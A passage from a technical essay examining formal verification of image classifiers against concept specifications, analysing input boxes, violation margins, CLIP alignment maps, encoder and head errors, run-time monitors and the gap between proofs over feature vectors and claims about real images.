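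The verification competition had the same problem. Until 2026 its rules allowed small violations of the constraints, so one tool could prove a property while another got credit for a counterexample to it. Under the new rules, the input of a proposed counterexample must satisfy its constraints exactly. If only the output violates its constraints, by at most 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the result no longer counts against a tool that reported a proof.

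SCIP 10.0, released in November 2025, has an exact mode that avoids rounding errors in linear problems. It can write a certificate that a separate program checks. For a linear program, the main part of the certificate is a list of multipliers for the inequalities, like the 1 and 0.7 in the example, and checking it takes only multiplication and addition. On a standard set of hard problems with whole-number unknowns, the exact mode solved 161 problem runs and the default mode solved 342. Where both succeeded, the exact mode took about seven times as long.

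The 2024 study predates this mode, but its small linear programs look like good candidates for it. However, the exact mode accepts only rational numbers, and scaling a concept direction to length 1 involves a square root. Someone would have to round the scaled directions first and account for the rounding error in the margin.

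## The input region and the published results

The linear program searches a box in feature space, and the choice of box largely decides whether a requirement passes.

### Why a proof can't cover every input

Without limits on the features, the requirement predict(x, truck) ⇒ wheels > ears fails for practically any classifier. Whether the label is "truck" depends on nine weighted sums of the 512 features, which are the leads of "truck" over the other nine classes. A feature vector can move any distance in hundreds of directions without changing these sums, so the label stays "truck". The lead of "wheels" over "ears" is a tenth weighted sum, whose weights come from CLIP and the alignment map. It changes along nearly all of these directions, so moving far enough one way makes "ears" score higher than "wheels". The exception is when the tenth set of weights is a combination of the other nine,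 which nothing in the method ensures.

Most of the vectors found this way match no photograph. Pixel space has the same problem, since an image of random pixel values is a valid input that the classifier must label. Mangal and colleagues write that verifying behavior on such inputs typically fails without producing useful counterexamples. They would rather check only inputs that resemble the data, but nobody knows a formula that admits all realistic images and excludes the rest. Defining a realistic photograph raises the same problem as defining a stop sign. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023) similarly write in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* that the conditions in which an autonomous system should work are often specified only implicitly, by the data its developers collected.

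### Boxes around photographs

Mangal and colleagues therefore build their boxes from RIVAL10 photographs. For the ResNet18 they try three kinds, which they call A1, A2 and A3. For CLIP, which they also check as a classifier in its own right, they use a fourth. Here is how each works for trucks:

| Region | Photographs used | Limits on each feature |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A1 | All that the ResNet18 labels "truck" | Lowest and highest value |
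| A2 | Those that it correctly labels "truck" | Lowest and highest value |
| A3 | Groups that share a neuron pattern, with one box per group | Lowest and highest value |
| CLIP boxes | All training photographs of trucks | Mean ± 0.25, 1 or 2 standard deviations |

A3 is based on the idea that a classifier may arrive at "truck" in different ways for different photographs. It groups the photographs using an existing method, which *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (2022) describes as recording how the neurons of one layer respond to each input and training a decision tree on the result. This gave 11 boxes for truck and 10 for car.

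To check that the CLIP boxes are in a sensible place, the mean embedding of a class was fed to an image generator guided by CLIP. The pictures for "car" are imperfect but have recognizable parts of cars. This is some evidence that the center of the box is in a sensible place, but the solver looks for counterexamples near the corners.

### What the solver found

The published CLIP experiments covered 37 specifications for truck and 32 for car, each in boxes of three sizes. The solver found a counterexample in all 207 checks. The violation margin, the largest amount by which the wrong concept can lead inside the box, was around 0.3 in the smallest boxes and grew to about 6 in the largest.

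We should expect a well-behaved model to fail this check too. Leaving the label conditions aside, the margin in a box of γ standard deviations is

μ·(q − p) + γ (σ₁|q₁ − p₁| + … + σ₅₁₂|q₅₁₂ − p₅₁₂|),

where μ is the mean embedding, σᵢ is the standard deviation of feature i, and p and q are the directions of the right and the wrong concept. The bracket adds up the worst case for all 512 features at once. In real photographs, some features favor the wrong concept while others favor the right one, and much of this cancels. If the features are independent and contribute equally, the lead of one concept over the other varies between photographs by √512 ≈ 23 times the contribution of a single feature. The corner of the smallest box shifts the lead by 0.25 × 512 = 128 times that contribution, which is 5.7 standard deviations of the lead. The corner of the largest box shifts it by 45. A predicate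 can hold on 95% of photographs with an average lead of only 1.6 standard deviations, so it has no chance in either box.

The formula can also be used to estimate how small a box would have to be. It is linear in γ, and a line through margins of 0.3 at γ = 0.25 and 6 at γ = 2 crosses zero at about γ = 0.16. This is only a rough estimate, because the label conditions make the relationship nonlinear and the two margins are approximate figures for many specifications.

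The authors published the ResNet18 margins as charts. The margins fall from A1 to A2 for every specification, and are lower overall for the A3 boxes than for either. The authors expected the drop from A1 to A2, because a model should satisfy more of these requirements on images it classifies correctly. But the A2 box lies inside the A1 box, so its margin can't be larger, whichever photographs one removes. Removing the same number of photographs at random would show how much of the drop has to do with correctness.

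Within a class, the margins differ a lot between specifications. For trucks, rectangular > patterned has the lowest margin in the A1 and A2 boxes, and wheels > colored eyes has a high one. The paper infers that the first is likely to hold whenever the classifier predicts "truck", and that the second is less likely to. But a margin describes the worst corner of a box, so it is weak evidence of what is likely. The share of truck photographs that satisfy each predicate would be better evidence.

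In three of the A3 boxes (two for truck and one for car), the violation was zero for every specification. Each of these boxes contains a single photograph, so the lower and upper limits of every feature coincide. The solver therefore has only one vector to check, and the "proof" amounts to comparing two readings. The margin should normally be negative rather than exactly zero, so the charts presumably show zero for any specification that holds. The other A3 boxes each seem to satisfy some specifications and violate others, which the authors take as a sign that each box captures a different scenario.

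Some of these checks cannot succeed because the threshold for attempting a proof is only 95%. A predicate can meet it and still fail on about 100 trucks. Any of those trucks that the classifier labels "truck" lies inside both the A1 and A2 boxes, so it is a real counterexample and no solver could prove the specification. Only a predicate without any of these counterexamples could be proved, and the paper doesn't say how many such predicates there are.

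Mangal and colleagues conclude that proofs are possible even for models as large as ResNet or CLIP, but that the properties hold only in small regions, as in proofs of local robustness. They say violations may point to real problems in the model or the specification, but were often caused by noise in the input region. I think "possible" is fair in terms of computing time, but they proved nothing for CLIP in any region, and for the ResNet18 the only boxes that passed every specification were single photographs. Concept specifications were meant to go beyond the neighborhood of one stored picture, which these results mostly fail to do.

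### How many new photographs a box would contain

The study doesn't report how many new photographs fall inside its boxes, but we can estimate the number roughly by assuming that the features are independent of each other.

RIVAL10 has about 2,100 training photographs per class. Add one new photograph of the same class and look at a single feature. Each of the 2,101 photographs is equally likely to have the highest value, and likewise the lowest. So the new one falls outside the old range with probability 2/2,101, or about 0.1%. It stays inside the ranges of all 512 features with probability

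(1 − 2/2,101)⁵¹² ≈ 0.61.

Roughly 39% of new photographs would therefore fall outside a minimum-to-maximum box in at least one feature. Even the loosest boxes in the study might exclude a large minority of ordinary trucks.

The A3 boxes would do much worse. If 2,100 photographs split evenly into 11 groups, each box would be built from about 190 of them, and by the same formula a new member of the group would have about a 0.5% chance of falling in its box. For a box built from a single photograph, the chance is zero. So the boxes with the lowest margins are also the least likely to contain new photographs.

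For the CLIP boxes, suppose also that each feature has a normal distribution. A value then lies within two standard deviations of the mean 95.45% of the time, and

0.9545⁵¹² ≈ 4.4 × 10⁻¹¹,

so the box contains about 1 in 23 billion embeddings. For one standard deviation it is about 1 in 10⁸⁵. These boxes are much too small to contain photographs and still too large for the specifications to hold.

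In reality the features are correlated, and this generally makes the boxes hold more. When features rise and fall together, a photograph that is extreme in one tends to be extreme in several, so the same few photographs account for most of the exits. For normally distributed features and a box centered on the mean, Šidák's inequality guarantees that correlation never lowers the share inside. For minimum-to-maximum boxes, the exit rate can't exceed 512 × 2/2,101, or about 49%, whatever the correlations, and it could be far below 39%. One can get a feel for the size of the effect by asking what would happen if the 512 features behaved like a smaller number of independent ones:

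| Independent features | New photographs outside the minimum-to-maximum box | Embeddings inside the two-standard-deviation box |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 512 | 39% | 1 in 23 billion |
| 100 | 9% | 1% |
| 50 | 5% | 10% |
| 10 | 1% | 63% |

The second estimate is much more sensitive than the first, and I wouldn't put weight on its exact value. The first has another bias, because the ResNet18's features are averages of ReLU outputs and so are never negative. If some truck already has the value zero for a feature, no new truck can fall below it. If this were true of all 512 features, only the upper limits would matter, and the exit rate would be 22%.

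A measurement from text classification also suggests that assuming independence is too pessimistic for small boxes. *NLP Verification* (2024) builds boxes around sentences in an embedding space and verifies a text classifier on them. The boxes fill only a tiny fraction of the space but contain up to 47.67% of newly generated sentences. For RIVAL10, one could build the boxes from the training photographs and count how many of the roughly 500 test photographs per class fall inside.

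### Counterexamples that match no photograph

Correlations between features help a box hold more photographs, but they also fill it with vectors that no photograph produces. Suppose two features always rise and fall together, so that the photographs lie along the diagonal of a square from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The minimum-to-maximum box is the whole square. It includes the corner (1, 0), which combines the highest value of one feature with the lowest value of the other. No photograph has this combination, but the solver can still use it.

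The solver also finds its counterexamples at such corners. A linear program with 512 unknowns reaches its maximum at a point where at least 512 of the conditions hold with equality. Only nine of the conditions concern the label, so the worst counterexample has at least 503 features exactly at their lower or upper limits. By comparison, an average photograph sets about half a limit, because an A1 box has 1,024 limits and comes from about 2,100 photographs (the average is somewhat higher if many photographs share a minimum of zero).

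The encoder may never output this combination of features for any image, even a meaningless one. Or some image may produce it but look like noise.

A positive margin is still meaningful despite this. The worst point is a corner, but the violations extend some way into the box and may include a real photograph. The first step is to look for photographs in the box that violate the specification, which takes one pass through the data. If there are any, the problem is real, and the classifier, the map or the specification needs attention. Otherwise, the counterexample remains unexplained.

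Adding conditions that real photographs satisfy would cut off some of the false corners. In the example with two features, limiting their difference would be enough. *Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) tried such limits on sums and differences of pairs of features, though for detecting unfamiliar inputs rather than for proofs. These conditions are linear, so they would fit into the linear program. But 512 features form 130,816 pairs with four limits each, which would add about 520,000 inequalities, and new photographs would be less likely to fall inside the region.

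### Checking at run time whether an input is in the box

A proof over a box doesn't cover images whose features lie outside it. Cheng and colleagues describe the usual arrangement, in which the verifier assumes that the features lie in the box and a monitor checks this for every input while the system runs. The check needs only 1,024 comparisons. When the monitor raises an alarm, the proof doesn't apply to that image and the system has to fall back on something else. Mangal and colleagues also suggest moving checks to run time, but they mean checks of the specifications themselves.

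The weakness of this arrangement is false alarms. If 39% of ordinary trucks fall outside the box, the monitor would reject them. Henzinger and colleagues had this problem with German traffic signs because they had fewer than 1,000 training images per class, so they enlarged the monitor's boxes by 10%. They were trying to detect unfamiliar kinds of images and did not need to prove anything about the boxes. For a concept specification, every enlargement increases the margin or leaves it unchanged, so a proof is less likely to exist for a box large enough to raise few false alarms.

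Some monitors, including one that Cheng and colleagues cite, raise an alarm only when the number of features outside their ranges exceeds a set limit. This reduces false alarms, but a proof that assumes all 512 features are in range no longer covers every image the monitor lets through. The verifier would have to search the larger set of feature values that the monitor allows.

Others replace one large box with several small ones. Henzinger and colleagues first cluster the feature vectors of each class, and found that this can make the monitor substantially more precise. The A3 boxes are similar, except that the groups come from neuron patterns. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (2021) adds a measure of how well the boxes cover the training data, which would be useful to report next to a violation margin.

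Boxes based on standard deviations also have the problem that they rely on the shape of the distribution. Cheng and colleagues recommend Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution, over the usual rule for normal ones. If the risks for all 512 features are added up, a box guaranteed to contain 95% of images must extend about 3.9 standard deviations from the mean if the features are normal, and about 101 if nothing is known about their distribution. The specifications for CLIP had already failed at 0.25 standard deviations.

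### Regions from activation patterns

*Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* describes a class by a pattern of which ReLU neurons are on and which are off. The pattern fixes a neuron's state if at least a fraction δ of the class's training images agree on it, and otherwise leaves the neuron free. The region consists of all inputs that match the pattern. It can have an irregular shape in pixel space and extend far from any stored image.

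The approach worked well on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. For a network with four layers of 256 neurons and δ = 0.99, a verifier proved that every input with the pattern for "1" gets the label "1". The pattern matches 84% of the test images of that digit (959 of 1,135). With δ = 1, fewer neurons have a fixed state, so the region is larger and includes 99% of the test images. But the proof then fails, and even adding a limit on pixel changes rules out only some of the wrong labels.

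Later work improved the trade by freeing the neurons that a proof doesn't need. Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, go through the neurons of a pattern one at a time, free each one, and keep it free if the verifier still finds a proof. These are their results for the three digits they discuss, on the same network:

| Digit | Neurons fixed at first | Neurons fixed at the end | Test images covered at first | Test images covered at the end |
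| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 751 | 480 | 71.5% | 98.8% |
| 1 | 745 | 491 | 70.1% | 98.6% |
| 4 | 712 | 506 | 75.2% | 97.5% |

For the digit 1, the starting coverage is lower than the 84% in the earlier paper. Freeing neurons one at a time takes one verifier call per neuron, so over 700 per digit. A variant that frees random groups of neurons needs about 30 calls and still covers about 93%. By comparison, boxes that allow each pixel of a stored image to change by 0.2 contain none of the MNIST test images.

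These coverage figures are much better than any for concept specifications, but the method doesn't transfer easily. The proofs cover the whole network, starting from the pixels, so every counterexample is an actual array of pixels. For a ResNet18, the proofs would have to include the encoder, which the reduction to feature vectors was designed to avoid. Geng and colleagues also estimated patterns for the fully connected layers of VGG-19, which have 8,192 neurons, and say that verifying these patterns is currently impossible.

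Using patterns only at the ResNet18's feature layer wouldn't help either. A pattern there specifies which features are zero and which are positive. Every point in an A3 box around photographs that share a pattern also has that pattern, and the box limits the size of the positive features too. The pattern alone would therefore define a larger region, which could contain more violations. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) lists both papers as related work. Patterns are still used mainly to prove which label a network gives, and nobody seems to have combined them with concept readings in a proof that includes the encoder.

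### Softer requirements

Since the margins for CLIP were lowest in the smallest boxes, Mangal and colleagues suggest checking a soft version of the strength predicate, but they don't define one. The simplest version would let the strength of "ears" exceed that of "wheels" by up to a fixed tolerance. Con_spec would need an extension to express this, but the linear program would barely change.

Such a requirement is always provable with a large enough tolerance, because the smallest tolerance that works equals the violation margin. The proof's value depends on whether that tolerance is small compared with the right concept's usual lead. The straight line through the CLIP margins gives a lead of roughly 0.5 for the mean embedding, so a tolerance of 0.3 would be more than half of it. The box also probably contains hardly any photographs.

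Another option is to measure the share of photographs in a group that satisfy each predicate, as Hu and colleagues do in their follow-up study, instead of covering every point of a region. This needs no box and can't produce an unreal counterexample. It supports only a statistical claim, but a fairly strong one is possible. If a predicate holds on all of 500 randomly chosen test photographs of trucks, we can say with 95% confidence that it fails on fewer than about 0.6% of truck photographs from the same source. A proof over a box tells us more than that only if the box covers a good share of real trucks.

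## What a completed proof says about images

Suppose the solver finds no counterexample to the stop-sign requirement anywhere in the chosen box. This result is about lists of 512 numbers, and several other things must be true before anyone can conclude that the classifier never labels a picture of a stop sign "speed limit".

### From the box to the picture

Let x be a picture of a stop sign, w its feature vector, z = Mw + d the mapped vector and v CLIP's own embedding of x. The conclusion follows from four premises:

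1. For every vector in the box, if "stop sign" has the highest mapped reading on the list of concepts, the head does not answer "speed limit".
2. The vector w lies in the box.
3. The mapped vector z is close enough to v that "stop sign" reads highest in z whenever it reads highest in v.
4. "Stop sign" reads highest in v whenever people see a stop sign in x.

People see a stop sign in image x, so CLIP's embedding ranks "stop sign" first. The mapped vector then ranks it first too, and because w lies in the box, the solver's result rules out the answer "speed limit". If any of these premises fails for x, we can't conclude anything about x from the proof.

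| Premise | Support |
| --- | --- |
| Solver's result over the box | Proved, apart from rounding |
| Features lie in the box | Estimated on samples, or checked for each picture at run time |
| Mapped vector agrees with CLIP | Measured on samples |
| CLIP agrees with people | Measured on samples for RIVAL10's concepts, assumed for "stop sign" |

The proved premise also has a small gap. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* points out that a certificate computed with real numbers need not hold for the floating-point network that actually runs. For a head with a single layer, this hardly matters unless two scores or two readings are nearly equal. Rounding inside the encoder doesn't affect the solver's result, which covers every vector in the box regardless of how it was produced. But that rounding can affect the other three premises, as can everything else between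 the scene and the features. The same paper cites a 6% difference in accuracy between image recognition pipelines when camera noise and image processing are counted as part of the system.

"Close enough" in the third premise has an exact meaning. Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, derive it for the similar problem of ranking captions. If the directions p and q have length 1 and p reads higher than q in v, the order survives any error that turns the embedding by less than the angle θ, where

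sin θ = (cos(v, p) − cos(v, q)) / ‖p − q‖.

Suppose the readings are 0.25 for "stop sign" and 0.19 for "speed limit sign", and the two directions have a cosine of 0.8 (all invented numbers). Then ‖p − q‖ is 0.63 and θ is 5.4 degrees. Affine maps from other classifiers missed CLIP's embedding by about 40 degrees on average. An error that large can easily reverse the order of the two readings. Whether it does depends on the error's direction, which has to be measured on pictures.

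Anyone who has the photographs needed for those measurements can also test the classifier on them directly, and the error rate they find will be no higher than the proof's limit. Suppose that for photographs of stop signs, the box misses 9%, the map reverses the order for 2%, and CLIP fails to rank "stop sign" first for 5%. The proof then implies that the classifier labels at most 16% of them "speed limit". Running the classifier on the same photographs gives the actual share, which can't exceed 16% because the classifier gives that label only when at least one premise fails. The proof also covers vectors that no test photograph produced, but only in the first premise.

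### Two read-outs of one feature vector

The label and the mapped concept readings both depend only on w, a vector of 512 numbers. The solver therefore shows that the two never conflict in the way the specification forbids, without comparing either to the image.

In the example with two features, the head outputs "speed limit" when w₂ is larger than w₁, and the stop-sign requirement holds on the whole square. Suppose the encoder returns (0.2, 0.9) for a photograph of a stop sign, perhaps because glare has hidden the lettering. The head then outputs "speed limit". The mapped vector is (0.2, 0.78), so the reading is 0.25 for "stop sign" and 0.97 for "speed limit sign". The "if" part of the requirement is false, so the requirement counts as satisfied, even though the classifier has made the mistake that the requirement was meant to exclude.

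The proof would still be valid if the encoder returned (0.2, 0.9) for every picture. The mapped vector would then fail to agree with CLIP, but the proof does not assume that agreement. The proof does rule out a head that answers "speed limit" when the mapped features point to a stop sign, which is a real defect that a classifier can have.

Both sides of the requirement depend only on w, so a system could also check it directly on each incoming picture. This takes only one multiplication by M (about 262,000 products of two numbers) and a few cosines. The proof makes this check unnecessary for pictures inside the box, because it guarantees that the check would never find a violation there. The check also works for pictures outside the box, which the proof does not cover.

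*Toward Guarantees for Clinical Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Formal Verification* (2026) offers a similar kind of guarantee for medical reports. A model writes findings and a diagnosis from a scan, and a solver checks whether the diagnosis follows from the findings under a set of clinical rules. The paper describes the result as a guarantee of internal consistency that isolates visual perception from deduction. If the model overlooks a fracture and correctly deduces from its findings that the bone is healthy, the check passes. A doctor can at least compare the written findings with the scan, whereas people can't interpret a feature vector.

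### How many mistakes start in the encoder

How much this matters depends on how often a classifier's mistakes are already in its features. Hu and colleagues tried to measure this with the 145 test photographs that the ResNet18 mislabels and CLIP gets right. If the mapped features lead to a different label from CLIP's, they call the mistake an encoder error. If the labels match, the features evidently still carried the right class, and they call it a head error. When both the encoder and the head are at fault, they count the mistake as an encoder error, because repairing the encoder would mean updating the head anyway. These definitions assume that the alignment map is good.

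This gives 61 encoder errors (42%) and 84 head errors (58%). The method can't assign the other 18 of the ResNet18's 163 mistakes, because CLIP is wrong on those images too.

A proof that the head always agrees with the mapped features about the class would address only the 84 head errors. Each of those errors is a counterexample, so no such proof exists for this classifier in any box that contains one. Even if someone repaired the head until the proof succeeded, the 61 encoder errors and the 18 unassigned photographs, nearly half of the original mistakes, could all remain.

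Some encoder errors would still violate a stricter requirement. By definition, an encoder error only means that the mapped features lead to a different label from CLIP's, which need not be the classifier's wrong answer. If the mapped features of a stop sign lead to "yield sign" and the head predicts "speed limit", the stop-sign requirement holds because "stop sign" doesn't score highest. The stricter requirement predict(x, speed limit) ⇒ speed limit sign > yield sign fails on the same image. Hu and colleagues don't report how often the mapped features and the head make the same mistake.

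They also compared the concept readings of mislabeled trucks with those of correctly labeled ones. The ResNet18 mislabels 28 of the 502 test photographs of trucks. CLIP gets 22 of these right, and those 22 consist of 8 encoder errors and 14 head errors. For each type of error, they measured how far the share of photographs satisfying each of the 324 concept comparisons differs from the share among correctly labeled trucks. The average difference was 0.115 for the encoder errors and 0.077 for the head errors. Ten of the 72 truck comparisons, including wheels > tail and text > horns, differed by 0.25 to 0.45 for the encoder errors, while only two differed by more than 0.2 for the head errors.

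One would expect this pattern if the labels "encoder" and "head" are right, but the groups are tiny. In a group of 8, one photograph changes a share by 12.5 percentage points. Chance differences shrink with the square root of the group size, so noise alone would make the average difference about 1.3 times as large with 8 photographs as with 14. The observed ratio is 1.5.

### Mistakes caused by an attack

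Deliberate attacks greatly increase the share of mistakes that come from the encoder. Hu and colleagues altered every test photograph with projected gradient descent, which adjusts the pixels step by step to make the classifier fail. In the first version of the attack, no pixel value could change by more than 8/255, about 3% of its range (an l-infinity limit). The ResNet18 then labeled none of the photographs correctly, and 93.27% of its mistakes counted as encoder errors.

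The concept readings changed along with the labels. On attacked photographs of trucks, most of the comparisons relevant to trucks changed noticeably, including wheels > tail, though a few, such as rectangular > horns, stayed within 0.05 of their usual rate. On the attacked photographs that the ResNet18 wrongly labeled "truck", most truck comparisons held, so many of these photographs would satisfy a requirement such as predict(x, truck) ⇒ wheels > ears even though none showed a truck. An attacker who changes the label by changing the features will therefore often change the readings to match, leaving the requirement satisfied.

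A second version of the attack limited the combined change over all pixels to 8/255 (an l2 limit, the square root of the sum of the squared changes). Accuracy stayed at 96.3%, and the authors call the ResNet18 robust to this attack. But the attack was very weak, because for a picture with 150,528 values, an l-infinity limit of 8/255 allows a combined change 388 times as large.

### Damaging the network on purpose

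To test whether their method finds the right part of the network, Hu and colleagues randomized weights not only in Residual Block 3 but also, in separate tests, throughout the encoder and in the head. They counted the two kinds of error each time:

| Damaged part | Encoder errors | Head errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 61 | 84 |
| Two neurons in every convolutional layer of the encoder | 4,271 | 405 |
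| The head | 101 | 4,571 |
| Residual Block 3, with the usual map | 1,183 | 3,064 |
| Residual Block 3, with a map fitted before the block | 438 | 3,809 |

When damage is spread through the encoder, 91% of the mistakes count as encoder errors, and when the head is damaged, 98% count as head errors. The fourth row is puzzling because the damage is in the encoder but 72% of the mistakes count as head errors. The paper does not explain this.

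The damage may have pushed the features in directions that change the head's prediction but barely affect the map. The map and the head weight the same 512 features differently, so one can fail while the other still works. If so, "head error" only means that the map could recover the right class from the features, and some of the original 84 head errors may also be faults of the encoder.

*Encoded but Disconnected* (2026), a study of vision-language models that answer questions, is more careful with similar labels. It sorts wrong answers partly by whether a middle layer already favored the right one. It stresses that its labels describe only observable conditions, without implying that the middle layer "knows the answer", and it tests the causal interpretation separately.

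A concept requirement compares the head with the map, so it can only rule out mistakes on which the two disagree, wherever the fault lies. The fault's location therefore matters less to the value of a proof than the table might suggest.

The row for the damaged head also contains a useful measurement that the paper doesn't discuss. The encoder and the map are intact in that test, and the damaged head is wrong on nearly every photograph, so the 101 encoder errors show how often the mapped features lead to a different class from CLIP's own embedding across almost the whole test set. The rate is 101 out of 4,672, or 2.2%. Among the photographs that the undamaged ResNet18 mislabels, it is 61 out of 145, or 42%. The map therefore agrees with CLIP very well overall but poorly on the photographs where the classifier goes wrong. This makes sense, since the map gets its input from the same features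 that misled the head. An average over all photographs is thus a bad guide to whether the third premise holds when someone needs it.

### A detector made from the same readings

Encoder errors might leave traces in the readings even when a given requirement is satisfied. Hu and colleagues built a run-time detector on this idea. For each class, they listed which of the 324 comparisons hold for at least 60% of clean, correctly labeled photographs, and which hold for at least 60% of bad ones. The detector raises an alarm if the comparisons that hold for an incoming picture overlap more with the bad list than with the good one. They used three quarters of the test photographs to build the lists and the rest to evaluate them.

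| Bad inputs | Bad inputs caught | Good inputs passed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Projected gradient descent, l-infinity | 67.8% | 79.2% |
| FAB attack, l-infinity | 68.3% | 95.0% |
| FGSM attack, l-infinity | 74.0% | 94.3% |
| Mixture of attacks | 63.1% | 84.7% |
| Projected gradient descent, l2 | 9.7% | 91.7% |
| Ordinary misclassifications | 16.3% | 95.1% |

The paper's introduction gives a detection accuracy of about 80% for both attacks and misclassifications. That is fair for the l-infinity attacks and the mixture, where the two columns average 78%. For ordinary misclassifications the average is 56%, and a coin flip would score 50%. At these rates, running the detector on all 5,000 test photographs would catch about 27 of the 163 mistakes and flag about 237 correct answers, so only about one in ten flagged answers would be a mistake.

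The results for individual classes look better but are hard to interpret. The detector caught 80% of the mistakes labeled "truck" while passing 61% of the correct answers. For horses it caught 50% and passed only 7.7%, so it flagged almost every correctly labeled horse. It caught at least 50% of the mistakes in every class, so the overall 16.3% can't be an average of the class results. The paper doesn't explain how the authors computed it. A quarter of 163 mistakes is only about 41 photographs, or four per class. The authors blame the small number of misclassifications available for building the patterns.

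The attack results show that the mapped readings contain some signs of an attack, mostly in comparisons that the requirements leave out. When an attack caused pictures to be wrongly labeled "truck", the truck comparisons looked normal, but those relevant to other classes were erratic. Someone who wants requirements that react to attacks could start with the comparisons for other classes, though an attacker who knew the requirements could target those too.

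### What the authors' defense secures

Mangal and colleagues anticipate part of this, writing that their verification is sound only with respect to the interpretation that the concept readings give to the predicates. Otherwise, they defend their approach by checking the readings statistically, using only concepts that pass, and hoping for better vision-language models. They call their assumptions strong but argue that these allow progress on a difficult problem.

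Their first point makes the proof correct if "stop sign reads highest" means, by definition, that it reads highest after the map. The third premise is then no longer needed as a separate step. But the fourth premise becomes stronger, because it now requires the mapped reading, computed from the classifier's own features, to rank "stop sign" first whenever people see one. The proof does not establish this claim about the encoder. Similarly, *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (2026) proves how well concept-based explanations recover a model's outputs, and leaves the meaning of the concepts to a separate evaluation.

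The statistical validation is that separate evaluation, but it averages over all photographs of a class, so the mislabeled ones barely affect the result. Even if all 28 mislabeled trucks violated a comparison, they would lower the rate at which it holds over the 502 photographs by only 5.6 percentage points. Hu and colleagues found that the chart for all trucks looks much like the chart for correctly labeled ones. Reporting the rates separately for mislabeled photographs would be more informative, using a larger set so that each class has more than a handful of them.

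Better vision-language models would help with the fourth premise as stated at the beginning, where CLIP takes the picture itself as input, but not with an encoder error. If the encoder gives two pictures the same feature vector, no map can separate them, whatever model supplies the target space. Two years later, Canizales and colleagues also apply their concept analysis to the head acting on the encoder's features, so their explanations have the same limit.

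The validation also covers only the conditions in the test photographs. Hu and colleagues found that their version of CLIP was 98.79% accurate on the unchanged photographs but only 14.8% accurate when the brightness changed. With ten classes, guessing would score about 10%. They don't state how large the changes were. Still, road signs have to be legible at noon and at dusk, so anyone writing a requirement for them would need to repeat the validation at different light levels.

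### The embedding gap

Two papers from 2025 describe the missing step in general terms. Both consider an ordinary program that calls a neural network. An embedding function turns things in the world into numbers for the network, and an unembedding function turns the network's output back into something the program can use. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* splits a proof about the whole program into three statements:

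- The network has some property stated in terms of its numerical inputs and outputs.
- Any network with this property, placed between the embedding and unembedding functions, has a property stated in terms of the world.
- Any component with the second property makes the whole program safe.

Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues use the same division in *Vehicle*. They use the term "embedding gap" for the lack of a practical method for establishing the middle statement.

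In the stop-sign case, the head is the network, and the embedding function is everything between the street and the feature vector, including the camera and the encoder. The linear program proves the first statement, that the head has the property. The middle statement would have to be that any head with this property, placed behind this encoder, never labels a picture of a stop sign "speed limit". The two-feature example shows that this can be false, because its head has the property but still mislabels the photograph whose features are (0.2, 0.9).

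Daggitt and colleagues close the gap for a car that has to stay on a straight road in a crosswind. A small network steers using the car's last two position readings. The safety proof requires the network to behave suitably whenever both readings are within 3.25 meters of the center of the road. The network's inputs are scaled so that a position of m meters becomes (m + 4)/8. Their tool uses this formula to convert the limits of ±3.25 meters to 0.09375 and 0.90625, then passes them to a verifier. It is provable that every position within the limits falls in the verified range, because the embedding function is a formula and "within 3.25 meters" is a condition that can be put into it. A trained encoder is also a formula, though an enormous one, but the condition "shows a stop sign" has no formula to put into it. The method was meant to avoid this difficulty.

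Text classifiers have a version of this problem that is closer to the one with images. *NLP Verification* proves that a classifier gives one label to a whole region around the embedding of a sentence. In its example, a user asks whether the other party in a chat is human. A language model asked to rephrase the question produced "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which is a different question. If the embedding of that sentence falls in the verified region, the proof guarantees that the classifier gives it the wrong label. The paper calls this an embedding error and proposes reporting how often it happens alongside the share of regions verified.

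One could do the same for concept requirements with little effort, using photographs that people have labeled. One would count the stop signs for which "stop sign" does not score highest after the map, and the other pictures for which it does. The first count measures how often the requirement fails to apply to a stop sign, and the second how often it constrains the classifier by mistake.

### What would close the gaps

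A bound on the map's error would establish the third premise if it limited (z − v)·(p − q), the part of the error that can reverse a comparison, for every picture in some set. Proving this bound would require including both the classifier's encoder and CLIP's, which the alignment map was meant to avoid.

The best guarantees for CLIP's image encoder are still loose. Xia and colleagues replace an encoder with a smoothed version that averages its embeddings over many noisy copies of a picture. They prove a lower limit on the cosine between the original embedding and the smoothed embedding of a slightly changed picture:

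cosine ≥ 2Φ(Φ⁻¹(S) − ε/σ) − 1.

ε is the size of the change in l2 norm, σ is the strength of the noise, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and S is a score between 0 and 1 that is higher when noise disturbs the embedding less. With S = 0.95, σ = 0.5 and ε = 0.25, the cosine is at least 0.75. For a CLIP model with added noise-reducing modules, the cosine provably stays above 0.5 for changes up to an average size of 0.455. Without the modules, that average is 0.101. A change of 0.455 spread evenly over a 224 by 224 pixel image alters each color value by less than a third of one of the usual 255 brightness steps.

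For concept comparisons, the angle is the bigger obstacle. The average size of 0.455 corresponds to a score S of about 0.94. Even for an unchanged picture, the formula then guarantees a cosine of only 0.89, which allows an angle of up to 27 degrees. The order of the invented readings, 0.25 and 0.19, was safe only up to 5.4 degrees. So the theorem can't guarantee that such a narrow lead holds, however small the change. It also covers only the surroundings of one picture at a time.

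A proof that included the classifier's encoder would start from pixels and could rule out encoder errors directly. Verifiers are starting to handle the necessary kind of network at small sizes. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) splits a network's weights across two GPUs and completes a proof for a ResNet on CIFAR-100, whose images are 32 by 32 pixels. Memory is still the limit, and most of it now goes to values that the verifier stores for individual neurons. A 224 by 224 image has 49 times as many inputs as a CIFAR-100 image.

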